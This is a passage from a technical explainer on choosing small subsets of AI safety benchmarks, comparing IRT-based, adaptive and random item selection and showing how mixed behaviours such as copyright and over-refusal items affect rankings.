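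The evaluator should also report where the chosen subset falls among the random subsets. Suppose the chosen subset has a rank agreement of 0.95 with the full benchmark, and 1,000 random subsets average 0.92. If 300 of the random subsets exceed 0.95, the chosen subset is better than average but not remarkable.

A search among random subsets is harder to beat than a single random draw. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) tests BestRand, a method built on random selection, mostly with five calibration models. BestRand's advantage was largest when there were few calibration models, and with hundreds or thousands it performed about as well as the strongest alternatives. Safety benchmarks have a few dozen models to learn from, which is closer to the case with few calibration models.

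### Measures of agreement

The root mean squared error (RMSE) measures how far the predicted safety rates are from the full ones:

RMSE = √( average of (predicted rate − full rate)² )

Squaring gives large errors more weight. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 9 points average 3 points but have an RMSE of 4.6. Whether an RMSE is good depends on how much the models differ. Predicting the same average rate for every model gives an RMSE about equal to the standard deviation of their rates. If that standard deviation is 2 points on a saturated benchmark, a subset with an RMSE of 2 points does about as well as predicting the average for every model.

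The two usual rank correlations are, for n models without ties,

Spearman = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall = 1 − 2 × (number of reversed pairs) / (number of pairs)

Agreement on the top models is the share of the k safest models on the full pool that are also among the k safest on the subset.

Here is how these measures compare for ten invented models with safety rates from 95% down to 77%, in steps of two points:

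| Result on the subset | RMSE | Spearman | Kendall | Top three kept | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five neighbouring pairs swaps places | 2.0 points | 0.94 | 0.78 | 2 of 3 | 40 of 45 |
| The safest model falls to fourth | 2.2 points | 0.93 | 0.87 | 2 of 3 | 42 of 45 |
| Every rate is 5 points too low | 5.0 points | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 | 45 of 45 |

In the top row, every model has moved one place, so the squared rank differences add up to 10. Spearman's correlation is 1 − 60/990, or 0.94, although the subset puts every model and its partner in the wrong order. Kendall's correlation is 1 − 10/45, or 0.78. This subset scores higher than the one that drops the safest model to fourth on Spearman's measure but lower on Kendall's, because Spearman's squares the rank differences, which penalizes one large move more than several small ones.

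Agreement on the top k models depends heavily on k. With the five swaps, the subset and full-benchmark rankings have different safest models, but they share two of their top three and all of their top four.

A high correlation is easier to reach when the models' scores vary widely. Suppose we add ten much less safe models, all in the right order, to the ten with swapped pairs. Spearman's correlation rises to 0.99 and Kendall's to 0.95, but all five swaps remain. Yauney and colleagues found a similar pattern. With ten questions chosen by Anchor Points, Kendall's correlation was 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and 0.43 on GPQA, a set of science questions. Yet on both benchmarks, models had to be at least 6 points apart for the subset to rank them reliably. Model accuracies ranged from 25% to 75% on BIG-Bench Hard but only from 21% to 45% on GPQA, which probably explains much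 of the difference in correlation. An evaluator who cares about the safest models should therefore also report the correlation among those models alone.

Ties also need care, because 25 equally weighted items allow only 26 different scores. If all the models pass every item in a subset, no pair is reversed, and the short formula for Kendall's correlation gives a perfect 1. Standard software adjusts for ties, but the correlation can still make a subset look better than it is. In the first invented matrix, items 2, 3 and 5 tied model A with B and C with D, yet Spearman's correlation is still 0.89 when tied models share their average rank.

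### Pairs that stay separated

Correlations combine easy and hard comparisons in one number, so it is useful to count separated pairs of models directly. A pair is separated if a paired test on the two models' responses finds a significant gap. The evaluator takes the held-out pairs that are separated on the full pool and calculates the share that remain separated, in the same direction, on the subset.

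Requiring a significant gap is much stricter than requiring the right order. In the earlier example, with safety rates of 92% and 88%, 50 random items rank the safer model first 78% of the time, but the sign test shows a significant gap in its favour only about 3% of the time.

Among the model pairs that the subset no longer separates correctly, the evaluator should report those with no significant gap separately from those with a significant gap in the wrong direction. When there is no significant gap, the evaluator knows that more items are needed, but has no such warning when the gap is reversed. Reversed gaps can also occur more often than the test's 5% level suggests, because the usual tests assume randomly selected items, and the subset's items weren't selected at random.

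Yauney and colleagues count pairs in the right order and don't require a significant gap on the subset. They group pairs by the size of the accuracy gap on the full benchmark and calculate the share that the subset ranks correctly in each group. The smallest gap with at least 80% correct is their summary measure. On MMLU-Pro, averaged over 100 splits, it was:

| Method | 50 questions | 100 questions |
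|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.6 points | 4.4 points |
| tinyBenchmarks | 5.2 points | 3.7 points |
| Anchor Points | 4.1 points | 3.7 points |

The margins of error are between 0.6 and 1.2 points, so the methods are hard to tell apart at 100 questions. On the three larger benchmarks, random sampling was competitive with the other methods once subsets had about 250 questions.

Yauney and colleagues also looked at 32 models with 8 billion parameters each. On the full MMLU-Pro, 51% of the pairs differed by at most 5 points, and with 25 questions no method reliably ranked models that were closer than that. With 1,000 questions the limit was about 2 points for most methods, and 21% of the pairs were still within it. Their paper describes comparisons below the limit as "not likely to be preserved", which is too strong. The limit marks an 80% chance of the right order, so a pair just below it may still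 have a 75% chance of being ranked correctly.

Their results also explain why small subsets often identify the best models on capability tests. With 25 questions, two thirds of the top model's comparisons had gaps above the limit, compared with one third for a model in the middle. On a saturated safety benchmark, the safest models have the closest scores, so they are likely to be the hardest to rank.

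### The full benchmark is also a sample

If two models disagree on 8% of items, the gap between them on HarmBench's 400 items has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a gap smaller than about 2.8 points could be due to the choice of prompts. If the two models are equally safe, a second set of 400 similar prompts would reverse their order about half the time. A subset that fails to reproduce such a small gap hasn't lost an established finding, so the count above starts from pairs that the full pool separates.

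Even this count includes some false differences. Fifty held-out models form 1,225 pairs, and about 5% of the pairs with no real difference will appear different in a test at the 5% level. A stricter threshold on the full pool removes most of these false differences.

The subset's items also count toward the full score, which raises the agreement between the two scores. In the coin-toss example, this overlap alone produced a correlation of 0.25. In general, the overlap produces a correlation of √(n/N) for a subset of n items out of N. That is 0.5 for 100 of HarmBench's 400 items and 0.09 for 50 of AIR-Bench's 5,694.

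Overlap matters for real data too. Suppose an evaluator splits a pool into two random halves, and the models' scores on them correlate at 0.90. Each half then correlates at 0.97 with the full pool, but at only 0.92 with a new pool as large as the full one. Two full-size pools would correlate at 0.95 with each other. A subset can therefore agree with its own benchmark more closely than a second benchmark of the same kind would.

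Overlap reduces the error in the safety rate by an exact factor:

subset rate − full rate = (1 − n/N) × (subset rate − rate on the other items)

If the score on 100 of 400 items differs from the full pool's score by 3 points, it differs from the score on the 300 items left out by 4 points. The 3-point error is the right one for predicting only the score on this pool, because the chosen items count towards that score. For a claim about similar prompts in general, this overlap makes the subset look more accurate than it is.

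To remove the overlap between the subset and the full benchmark, the evaluator can split the items at random, as well as the models, then choose the subset from one half of the items and compare it with the other half. This leaves fewer items to choose from, but it is better than the simplest method, which is to compare the subset with the items left out. That comparison can make a good selection method look worse than it is. If the method has taken the items that best separate the models, nearly all models may get the same result on each remaining item, so those items rank the models poorly.

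Yauney and colleagues did this. When they chose questions from a whole benchmark, the smallest reliably ranked gap hardly changed on the three larger benchmarks and rose more on GPQA, which has only 448 questions. When they chose separately within each MMLU-Pro subject, the gap rose by an average of 1.2 points for random questions, 1.1 for tinyBenchmarks and 0.4 for Anchor Points. Random selection can't overfit to the questions it draws from, so its rise must come from the lost overlap and from chance differences between the halves. The similar rise for tinyBenchmarks is therefore not evidence that it overfits.

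## What small subsets have recovered on safety benchmarks

Two research groups have tested small subsets of safety benchmarks on held-out models. Both found that a short, well-chosen test can rank models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, and that randomly chosen items often do just as well once the test has about 50 items.

### Six benchmarks, with ten models held out

The figures below come from the September 28 version of a study that Spagliardi and colleagues first released in June 2026. It covers 82 models on AIR-Bench 2024, 77 on Anthropic Red Team, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, and 29 on SafetyBench and WMDP. In each trial they held out ten models at random and used the rest to fit the IRT model and choose the items. The rank agreement (Spearman's correlation with the full ranking) is an average over 70 to 100 random splits.

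The table shows how many items the adaptive test needed for an average rank agreement of 0.90, and how other methods performed with the same number of items. The two greedy methods use IRT to build static subsets, and one of them also sets quotas for difficulty. "Entropy" is the binary version of DISCO, which keeps the items that split the calibration models most evenly.

| Benchmark | Items | Adaptive | Greedy | Greedy with quotas | Anchor Points | Entropy | Random |
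|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
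| SafetyBench | over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The adaptive test never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, and the search stopped at just over 3,000 items because random sampling was already ahead.

With only ten models, a ranking can reach an agreement of 0.90 and still contain large mistakes. The earlier example with every neighbouring pair swapped scored higher than that, and swapping two models that are three places apart gives 0.89. A test with this level of agreement is good enough for a rough leaderboard but not for choosing between two similar models.

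On AIR-Bench, six adaptively chosen items did much better than six random ones. Six items allow only seven different safety rates, so some of the ten models must tie, but ties don't explain the difference. Scoring the same random items by IRT ability, which breaks most ties, raised the agreement only from 0.73 to 0.74. Across all six benchmarks, ability scores improved the random baseline by at most 0.01, and on WMDP they lowered it from 0.86 to 0.80, so the gains come from the choice of items rather than the scoring.

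No static method was best on every benchmark. Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that IRT-based subsets are generally more reliable than Anchor Points and entropy at small sizes, and the greedy method clearly beat entropy on AIR-Bench and WMDP. But entropy did as well as the adaptive test on SimpleSafetyTests and Anthropic Red Team, where most models score close to the maximum. An evaluator can compute entropy by counting how many models fail each item, without fitting an IRT model. Choosing items by total Fisher information was the weakest IRT method, with an agreement of only 0.68 on Anthropic Red Team.

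### How much of the saving needs a method

On AIR-Bench, Spagliardi and colleagues report savings of 99.9% for the adaptive test and 99.8% for a static subset. These figures compare each method with the full benchmark, and random sampling also saves most of the items. The study gives results at a second, usually larger, size for each benchmark, so we can work out roughly how many random items would reach 0.90:

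| Benchmark | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 | 7 to 38 |
| HarmBench | 10 to 17 | 10 to 17 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 | 21 to 63 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 | 52 to 260 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 | 79 to 234 |
| SafetyBench | not reached | about 556 |

Of AIR-Bench's 5,694 items, the adaptive test uses 6 and a random sample uses at most 38, so the adaptive test saves at most 32 responses per model. That saving matters if each response needs an expensive attack or a human grader, but hardly matters for plain prompts with an automatic judge. The adaptive test could save more over random sampling on Anthropic Red Team and WMDP, up to about 200 and 150 items respectively.

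The exact item counts are also unstable. In the conference abstract of the same study, Spagliardi and colleagues report that the adaptive test uses 99.7% fewer AIR-Bench items and the static subset 99.0% fewer, which leaves about 17 and 57 items. The percentages in the later version leave about 6 and 11. Agreement rises slowly in this range, from 0.91 with 6 adaptive items to 0.94 with 38, so a small change in measured agreement can triple the number of items needed to reach 0.90.

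The IRT methods clearly failed on SafetyBench, although they beat random sampling with 19 items, where their agreement was about 0.71 compared with 0.46. With 68 items, the adaptive test was still at 0.70, and random sampling had caught up. With more than 3,000 items, the adaptive test reached only 0.82, while random sampling reached 0.97.

The chosen items must rank the models differently from the benchmark as a whole, because adding thousands of items would have fixed a problem caused mainly by chance. The scoring doesn't explain the problem, since random items scored with the same fitted IRT model also reached 0.97. One possible cause is that only 19 models were available to estimate the properties of 11,435 items. Another is that the items with the highest discriminations may come mostly from a few of the benchmark's seven categories. The study doesn't test either explanation. Spreading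 the choice over difficulty helped, and the greedy method with quotas reached 0.84 with 68 items, the best result at that size.

### Short tests from eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, published their study in August 2026. They used eight benchmarks, including HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench-Hard and TruthfulQA. They collected their own responses from up to 192 models at temperature zero and scored each benchmark with the judge its makers prescribed. They held out 25% of the models in each of 20 random splits.

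Their main measure is the error (RMSE) in predicting the full score from the short test. For comparison, they drew 100 random subsets of each size, with the same number of items from each benchmark as the chosen subset, and predicted full scores the same way.

They built three static 25-item tests, one for each of three broad abilities they found underlying the eight benchmarks. The last column shows an estimate of how many random items would give the same error, assuming that random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items.

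| 25-item test | Error, chosen | Error, random | Rank agreement, chosen | Rank agreement, random | Equivalent random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 44 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 34 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 27 |

Choosing the items cut the error by 24% for refusal strictness, 15% for truthfulness and 3% for contextual harm. The truthfulness test has the lowest error but ranks the models least accurately, probably because their truthfulness scores are closer together. If we treat the rank agreement as an ordinary correlation, the standard deviation of the models' scores works out to about 7 points for truthfulness and 14 for the other two tests.

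In a post about the study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe these errors as about 5% of a standard deviation. That can't be right if the rank agreements are correct, because an error so small would normally give an agreement above 0.99. The errors make more sense as fractions of the full score, so 0.047 would mean 4.7 percentage points. With errors of that size, a subset can't separate two models with nearly equal scores.

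Rank agreement on TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60 when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues spread the same number of items over a single test of all eight benchmarks instead of concentrating them on one ability.

They also tried adaptive testing on individual benchmarks. With ten items, the error on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard was 18 to 34% lower than with ten random items, and rank agreement was 0.92 to 0.94. By the square-root rule, ten adaptive items were as accurate as 15 to 23 random ones. The reported saving of 97 to 99% is again relative to the full benchmark, and 23 random items would already save 92% on HarmBench.

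The advantage shrank quickly as the tests got longer:

- With 25 items, the adaptive test's error was only 4 to 21% lower than that of random items.
- With 50 items, random sampling matched or beat the adaptive test's error on five of the eight benchmarks.
- For a combined score over all eight benchmarks, with OR-Bench-Hard reversed so that a high score means more refusals, 25 adaptive items had 22% less error than 25 random ones. Random sampling needed about 55 items to match them, and beyond 100 items the two were indistinguishable.
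- The static test for the combined score beat random sampling from 10 to 50 items and fell behind after that.

The square-root rule predicts 41 random items for the combined score, but the study found that about 55 were needed. The equivalent numbers above may therefore be somewhat too low, although they are of the right order of magnitude. The adaptive test kept its advantage over random sampling for longer when used to rank models. It reached a ranking agreement of 0.92 on the combined score with 25 items, while random sampling needed 75 to 100 to do the same.

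Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also compared 134 models in pairs. For 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs, a 40-item test could distinguish the two models on at least one of eight benchmarks. Trying all eight takes 320 items, and a pair counts as distinguished if the models differ in any of the measured behaviours, such as refusing harmless requests. The result therefore doesn't mean that 40 items can show which of two models is safer. In the remaining 41 pairs, the two models had similar abilities on every benchmark, but in half of these pairs they disagreed on at least 1,052 individual items.

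Both studies split the models at random, so closely related models can fall on both sides of the split. In the larger study, 36 of the 192 models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and GPT-4o mini appears both with and without a date in its name. The results therefore apply mainly to new models from families already in the studies.

A third analysis, *BenchMIRT* (2026) from the research institute Ai2, used much larger subsets. It fitted an IRT model with several abilities to 100 models' results on 16 benchmarks, ten of them for safety. The most informative 10% of the questions, about 3,400, gave nearly the same picture of the models' abilities as the full set, but Ai2 reports no result for a random 10%. The plain average score was slightly better than the fitted abilities at ranking models on randomly held-out items, which fits the finding that IRT scoring by itself adds little.

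### Why choosing items helps most in very short tests

A random sample's rank agreement depends on how much the models differ. Let s² be the variance of the models' full safety rates, and v the variance that one random item adds to the comparison between them. With n random items the sampling error has a variance of v/n. If that error is unrelated to the full rate, the correlation between the subset rate and the full rate is

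s / √(s² + v/n) = √( n / (n + m) ), where m = v/s²

When n equals m, the sampling error varies as much as the models themselves do, and the correlation is 0.71.

The formula ignores the finite-pool correction and is only approximate for rank correlations, but it fits the results of Spagliardi and colleagues fairly well. On AIR-Bench, six random items had an agreement of 0.73, which gives m ≈ 5 and predicts 0.94 for 38 items, close to the reported 0.93. On SafetyBench, 68 items had an agreement of 0.70, which gives m ≈ 71 and predicts 0.46 for 19 items, the same as the reported value. On the other four benchmarks, the prediction for the second subset size is off by at most 0.07.

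Better items matter less as the test grows, because the curve flattens and the supply of very good items runs out. For example, a pool of 1,000 items whose difficulty suits the models might have 20 sharp items with a discrimination of 2 and 980 ordinary ones with a discrimination of 1. Each sharp item gives Fisher information of 1, and each ordinary item gives 0.25. If abilities have a variance of 1 and the total information is I, the correlation between estimated and true ability is about √(I/(1 + I)).

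| Items | Sharp items in a random sample, on average | Correlation, best items | Correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 200 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A chosen subset of up to 20 items contains only items that separate models sharply. Larger subsets must also include ordinary items, which separate models no better than most items in a random sample.

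Random sampling catches up on AIR-Bench at about 50 items mainly because 50 ordinary items are enough. Spagliardi and colleagues give a similar explanation, but they add that a larger random sample is more likely to include the sharp items by chance. That can't explain much, because 50 items are less than 1% of AIR-Bench, so a random sample of 50 contains on average less than 1% of its sharp items. In the imaginary pool, a random sample of 50 includes just one of the 20 sharp items, yet it does almost as well as the best 50.

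This explains why random sampling catches up with chosen subsets. It sometimes overtakes them because a chosen subset may favour certain kinds of item, and adding more items of the same kind doesn't remove that systematic error. A random sample has no systematic error, and its sampling error shrinks towards zero as it grows. Systematic error is easy to miss in a ten-item test, where chance errors are larger, but it can be most of the remaining error in a test of several hundred items.

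### Why the studies disagree about HarmBench

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write in their post that their efficiency results agree with those of the earlier study. Both studies broadly found large gains for very short tests and small or no gains for longer ones, but they differ on HarmBench. One found that ten adaptive items had clearly less error than ten random ones. The other found no advantage for adaptive tests. Agreement was 0.88 for both methods with 9 items, and with 17 items it was 0.92 for random sampling and 0.90 for adaptive tests.

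The groups' use of different measures probably isn't the whole explanation. If an adaptive test has a rank agreement of 0.92 to 0.94 and 18 to 34% less error than a random one, the random test's agreement should be roughly 0.80 to 0.91, so rank correlation should also have shown some advantage for the adaptive test.

The items are a more likely cause. HarmBench's 400 text items include 100 that ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. Spagliardi and colleagues used all 400. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 296, including 196 direct harmful requests. Removing the copyright items would leave 300, close to their total, although they don't say that they removed them. Stewart and colleagues, who used the same HELM data as Spagliardi and colleagues, estimated that the ability behind the copyright items correlates at only 0.45 with the ability behind direct requests and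 0.60 with the ability behind requests in a longer context. Ai2 also found that the copyright items had much less to do with safety than the rest.

An IRT test that assumes one ability may select mostly one kind of item and too few of the other, even though copyright makes up a quarter of the full score. A random sample contains about the right share of both. The Anchor Points result fits this explanation, since its weights should keep the copyright items properly represented and it had the highest agreement of all, 0.94, with 17 items. This is conjecture, because neither group compared selection with and without the copyright items.

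Several other differences could also contribute:

- **Models.** The smaller study had 67 HarmBench models for calibration in each split, and the larger one about 128. More models should give better estimates of which items discriminate well.
- **Judges.** Spagliardi and colleagues relied on HELM's judges, and the other group used the judge that HarmBench's makers prescribed. Stewart and colleagues warn that their own results may not hold under HarmBench's original scoring.
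- **Fitting.** Stewart and colleagues' two-parameter fit to the same HELM data was poor. If Spagliardi and colleagues' fit had a similar fault, it would have misled the choice of items. The small difference between their two random baselines (0.92 and 0.91) suggests that the ability estimates were sound, but ability estimates can survive errors in the discriminations that would ruin selection.

Running both selection methods on both response matrices would distinguish between these explanations. A simple first step would be to remove the 100 copyright items from the HELM matrix and repeat the comparison, which requires no model queries.

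Random sampling works well on HarmBench because its m is about 3, the smallest of the six benchmarks, so a dozen or so random items are enough for an agreement of 0.90. Spagliardi and colleagues instead argue that the benchmark is easy to compress because the models vary little. Little variation should have the opposite effect, because it makes m large and models hard to rank. The models also vary a lot. Stewart and colleagues report an average score of 0.776 for closed models and 0.507 for open ones, and that gap alone implies a standard deviation of about 13 points across all the models.

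### Predicting the gain from the spread of discrimination

Spagliardi and colleagues propose the coefficient of variation of the fitted discriminations as a rule of thumb for judging in advance whether choosing items is worth the effort. Their results allow a rough test of this rule.

The table compares the coefficient with the gain in rank agreement over the better of the two random baselines, at the sizes given earlier. For SafetyBench, it also shows the IRT methods' gain with 19 items.

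| Benchmark | Coefficient of variation | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biology) | 0.97 | +0.04 |
| SafetyBench | 0.93 | +0.25 with 19 items, −0.15 with over 3,000 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 0.92 | +0.17 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 0.69 | +0.12 |
| HarmBench | 0.61 | −0.02 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.46 | +0.16 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.20 using the 19-item figure for SafetyBench and −0.31 using the other figure. With only six benchmarks, the correlation would have to be about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The sizes also differ between benchmarks, but the comparison gives little support to the rule.

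SimpleSafetyTests is the clearest exception, with the lowest coefficient and one of the largest gains, probably because the coefficient ignores difficulty. In the earlier three-item example, an item of suitable difficulty for a model gave about a hundred times as much information as an equally discriminating one that was far too easy. Most items on a saturated benchmark are too easy for most models, so a method can gain a lot just by finding the hard ones. The entropy results support this explanation. Entropy uses only the share of models that pass each item, yet it reached 0.92 on SimpleSafetyTests, slightly more than the adaptive test.

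Spagliardi and colleagues' results show a large advantage for adaptive selection on SimpleSafetyTests, 0.91 compared with 0.75. Yet they describe the advantage as limited, and explain this by reporting that information is spread fairly evenly over the items. They measured that information for a model of median ability, so the even spread may not hold for less safe models, which fail more of the items.

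HarmBench is an exception because random sampling already does well on it, which the coefficient doesn't measure. WMDP has the highest coefficient but only a small gain. That coefficient comes from a fit to just 29 models, so part of the spread may be noise.

Even a better predictor would save little work, because calculating the coefficient already requires a response matrix and a fitted IRT model. With those, an evaluator can directly compare chosen and random subsets on held-out models in at most a few more hours of computing. Spagliardi and colleagues ran all their fits and selection methods on ordinary processors in one to two hours.

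## Subsets of benchmarks that mix several behaviours

A subset can rank most models correctly and still leave out a behaviour that the full benchmark measures. Suppose a pool has 300 direct harmful requests and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text, and two models have these safety rates:

| | Model K | Model L |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests (300 items) | 95% | 85% |
| Copyright requests (100 items) | 40% | 80% |
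| Full pool | 81.25% | 83.75% |

L is 2.5 points ahead on the full pool, but K is 10 points ahead on a subset that contains only direct requests. If w is the share of copyright items, on which L leads by 40 points, the models tie when 10 × (1 − w) = 40 × w, which gives w = 20%. K scores higher on average on a 20-item subset with fewer than four copyright items. A longer subset with the same mix only makes K's lead more certain.

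### How selection drops a behaviour

One-dimensional IRT estimates a single ability for each model and gives an item high discrimination if responses to it closely follow that ability. When most items in the pool are direct requests, the estimated ability mainly reflects how models respond to direct requests. A copyright item may therefore get low discrimination even if it separates models sharply on copyright.

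The size of the effect depends on the correlation r between the two abilities. If an item has discrimination a with respect to its own behaviour, its discrimination with respect to the other is approximately

a × r / √(1 + a²(1 − r²)/2.89)

With a = 2 and r = 0.45, the copyright item's apparent discrimination is 0.62. Fisher information depends on the square of discrimination, so the item appears to give about a tenth as much information as a direct request that also has a = 2. A method that ranks items by information will select all the good direct requests before any copyright items.

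Ranking by entropy can distort the mix in the opposite direction. If most models pass nearly all the direct requests and about half the models pass each copyright request, the copyright items have the highest entropy and fill the subset.

### Three kinds of request in HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests explains how models respond to safety benchmarks. They considered four datasets from HELM Safety, but on three the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, which left too little variation to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, it was 67%.

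Of the 398 HarmBench items in their matrix of 81 models, 199 are standard items, which make a harmful request directly. Another 99 are contextual items, which supply material and ask the model to use it. For example, an item might give an email and ask for a reply that persuades the sender to click a malware link. The other 100 are the copyright items.

As in their comparison of discriminations, Stewart and colleagues judged each version of IRT by how well it predicted hidden responses:

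| Version | Abilities per model | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|---|
| Best one-dimensional version | 1 | 0.322 |
| Abilities found without using item categories | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Standard, contextual and copyright | 3 | 0.258 |
| HarmBench's seven harm domains | 7 | 0.255 |

A log-loss of 0.322 means the predictions gave the actual response a geometric mean probability of about 72%. With three abilities, this rises to 77%. The three-ability version also has fewer parameters than the best one-dimensional version (1,039 compared with 1,275), so extra flexibility doesn't explain the gain.

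On each of the five splits, all twenty runs with three abilities beat all twenty runs of the best one-dimensional version, so an unlucky fit doesn't explain the advantage either. The one-dimensional two-parameter fit to these data does seem to have gone wrong, however.

Much of the gain seems to come from separating the copyright items. When Stewart and colleagues removed them, using separate abilities for the standard and contextual items lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. This raised the average probability assigned to the observed results from about 74.6% to 75.7%. The two comparisons use different one-dimensional versions, so their gains aren't strictly comparable. The smaller gain appeared in all five splits, but they caution that it doesn't prove that standard and contextual requests test two distinct tendencies.

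They suggest that copyright items differ from the other items because reproducing a text depends mostly on what the model memorized in training. A model that hasn't memorized a song's lyrics is unlikely to reproduce them, even if it doesn't refuse the request.

The estimated correlations between the three abilities show how often the choice of items would matter. If abilities follow bell curves, two abilities with correlation r put a random pair of models in opposite orders with probability arccos(r)/π:

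| Abilities | Correlation | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Standard and contextual | 0.785 | 21% |
| Contextual and copyright | 0.603 | 29% |
| Standard and copyright | 0.451 | 35% |

These figures describe one group of models, many of them related, and depend on HELM's scoring. Stewart and colleagues counted a response as safe only if both judges gave it the top score. They conclude that one ability is too few but don't claim that three is the true number.

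### Models with equal ability from different developers

If one ability explained every response, two models with the same ability would be equally likely to pass any given item, whoever built them. Stewart and colleagues checked this for 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands of estimated ability and compared the odds of passing each item between the two developers' models within each band. They then simulated 5,000 response matrices with no developer differences and set the threshold for flagging an item so that no item exceeded it in 95% of those matrices.

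They flagged 13 of the 398 items when they matched models on one overall ability, but only one when they matched models separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability. A second method, which didn't group the models into bands, flagged 17 and two items, respectively.

Models K and L show how a single score can produce such flags. If two developers' models have the same total score but different strengths, they will differ on copyright items even if each model's copyright ability fully explains its responses to them. Matching the models on copyright ability removes the difference.

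Stewart and colleagues don't claim that this explains all the flags. They estimate the separate abilities from the same items they test, so a real difference between developers on copyright could be counted as a difference in copyright ability. The groups are also small, and models from one developer share training methods, which may have inflated the original count of flags. When they used HarmBench's seven harm domains instead, they still flagged two cybercrime items.

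Items like these matter more in a short test. In a subset of 25, one item accounts for 4 points of the safety rate, more than the 2.3-point gap between the average HarmBench rates of Anthropic's models (88.9%) and OpenAI's (86.6%). An evaluator comparing developers should therefore check how many flagged items a subset contains.

### Benchmarks that reward opposite behaviour

The problem is worse when a pool combines several benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each of 134 models on each of eight benchmarks. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits, called factors, that would explain the correlations between the abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors after the benchmarks that define them:

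| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC |

Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so the two benchmarks reward largely the same behaviour. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77). By the arccos formula, the model that does better on HarmBench does worse on OR-Bench-Hard in about three quarters of pairs of models. Truthfulness is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01), so a subset chosen for one gives almost no information about the other. Contextual harm and refusal strictness correlate at 0.65.

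A benchmark's description doesn't reliably show which factor it belongs to. Do-Not-Answer is a set of harmful questions, yet it groups with TruthfulQA. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored only two of the eight benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, by searching responses for fixed strings of text, so the factor those two share may partly reflect the scoring method. They describe the factor names as summaries of the statistical pattern and say they can't tell from their data whether there are two factors or three. In a separate analysis of individual items, a third factor improved predictions for held-out models, but the two-factor model had the better BIC. Both analyses rejected a single factor.

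Averaging benchmarks that reward opposite behaviour makes the models' scores more alike and therefore harder to rank. If k scores each have a variance of 1 and an average correlation of c, their mean has a variance of

(1 + (k − 1)c) / k

For HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, c is −0.18, which gives a variance of 0.21. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that a refusal scores 1, changes c to 0.78 and the variance to 0.85. The unreversed average therefore has a quarter of the variance of the reversed one. If the sampling error per item stays the same, ranking the models equally well with the unreversed average takes about four times as many random items.

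Fonseca Rivera and colleagues observed this effect on held-out models. With 25 adaptively chosen items, reversing OR-Bench-Hard raised the rank agreement for the three-benchmark average from 0.79 to 0.96. With 25 random items, it raised the agreement for the average of all eight benchmarks from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any of their selection methods achieved over random sampling.

But reversing a benchmark also changes what the average measures. A model that refuses every request, harmful or harmless, now gets a perfect score. That is acceptable in a test of refusal strictness but not in one meant to reward models for being both safe and useful. An evaluator who cares about both should report the rates for harmful and harmless requests separately.

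A single benchmark can also test opposing behaviours. WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that check for excessive refusal. Ai2 found in its BenchMIRT analysis that results on the harmful prompts mostly followed a general safety ability, while results on the harmless prompts mostly followed general reasoning. A method that selects prompts for their information about safety would therefore tend to drop the harmless ones. A model that refuses everything would score 89% on the full benchmark and 100% on a subset with only harmful prompts.

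A random sample of 25 includes about three of the harmless prompts on average, and about 5% of such samples include none. Ai2 used only open models released by March 2025 and notes that a different set of benchmarks could reveal different abilities.

### Separate subsets, quotas and several abilities

The simplest solution is to choose a subset for each behaviour and report its score separately. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this with three 25-item tests, one per factor. Rank agreement on TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60 when they pooled all eight benchmarks instead. By the earlier formula for random samples, √(n/(n + m)), halving the number of items would cause about the same drop.

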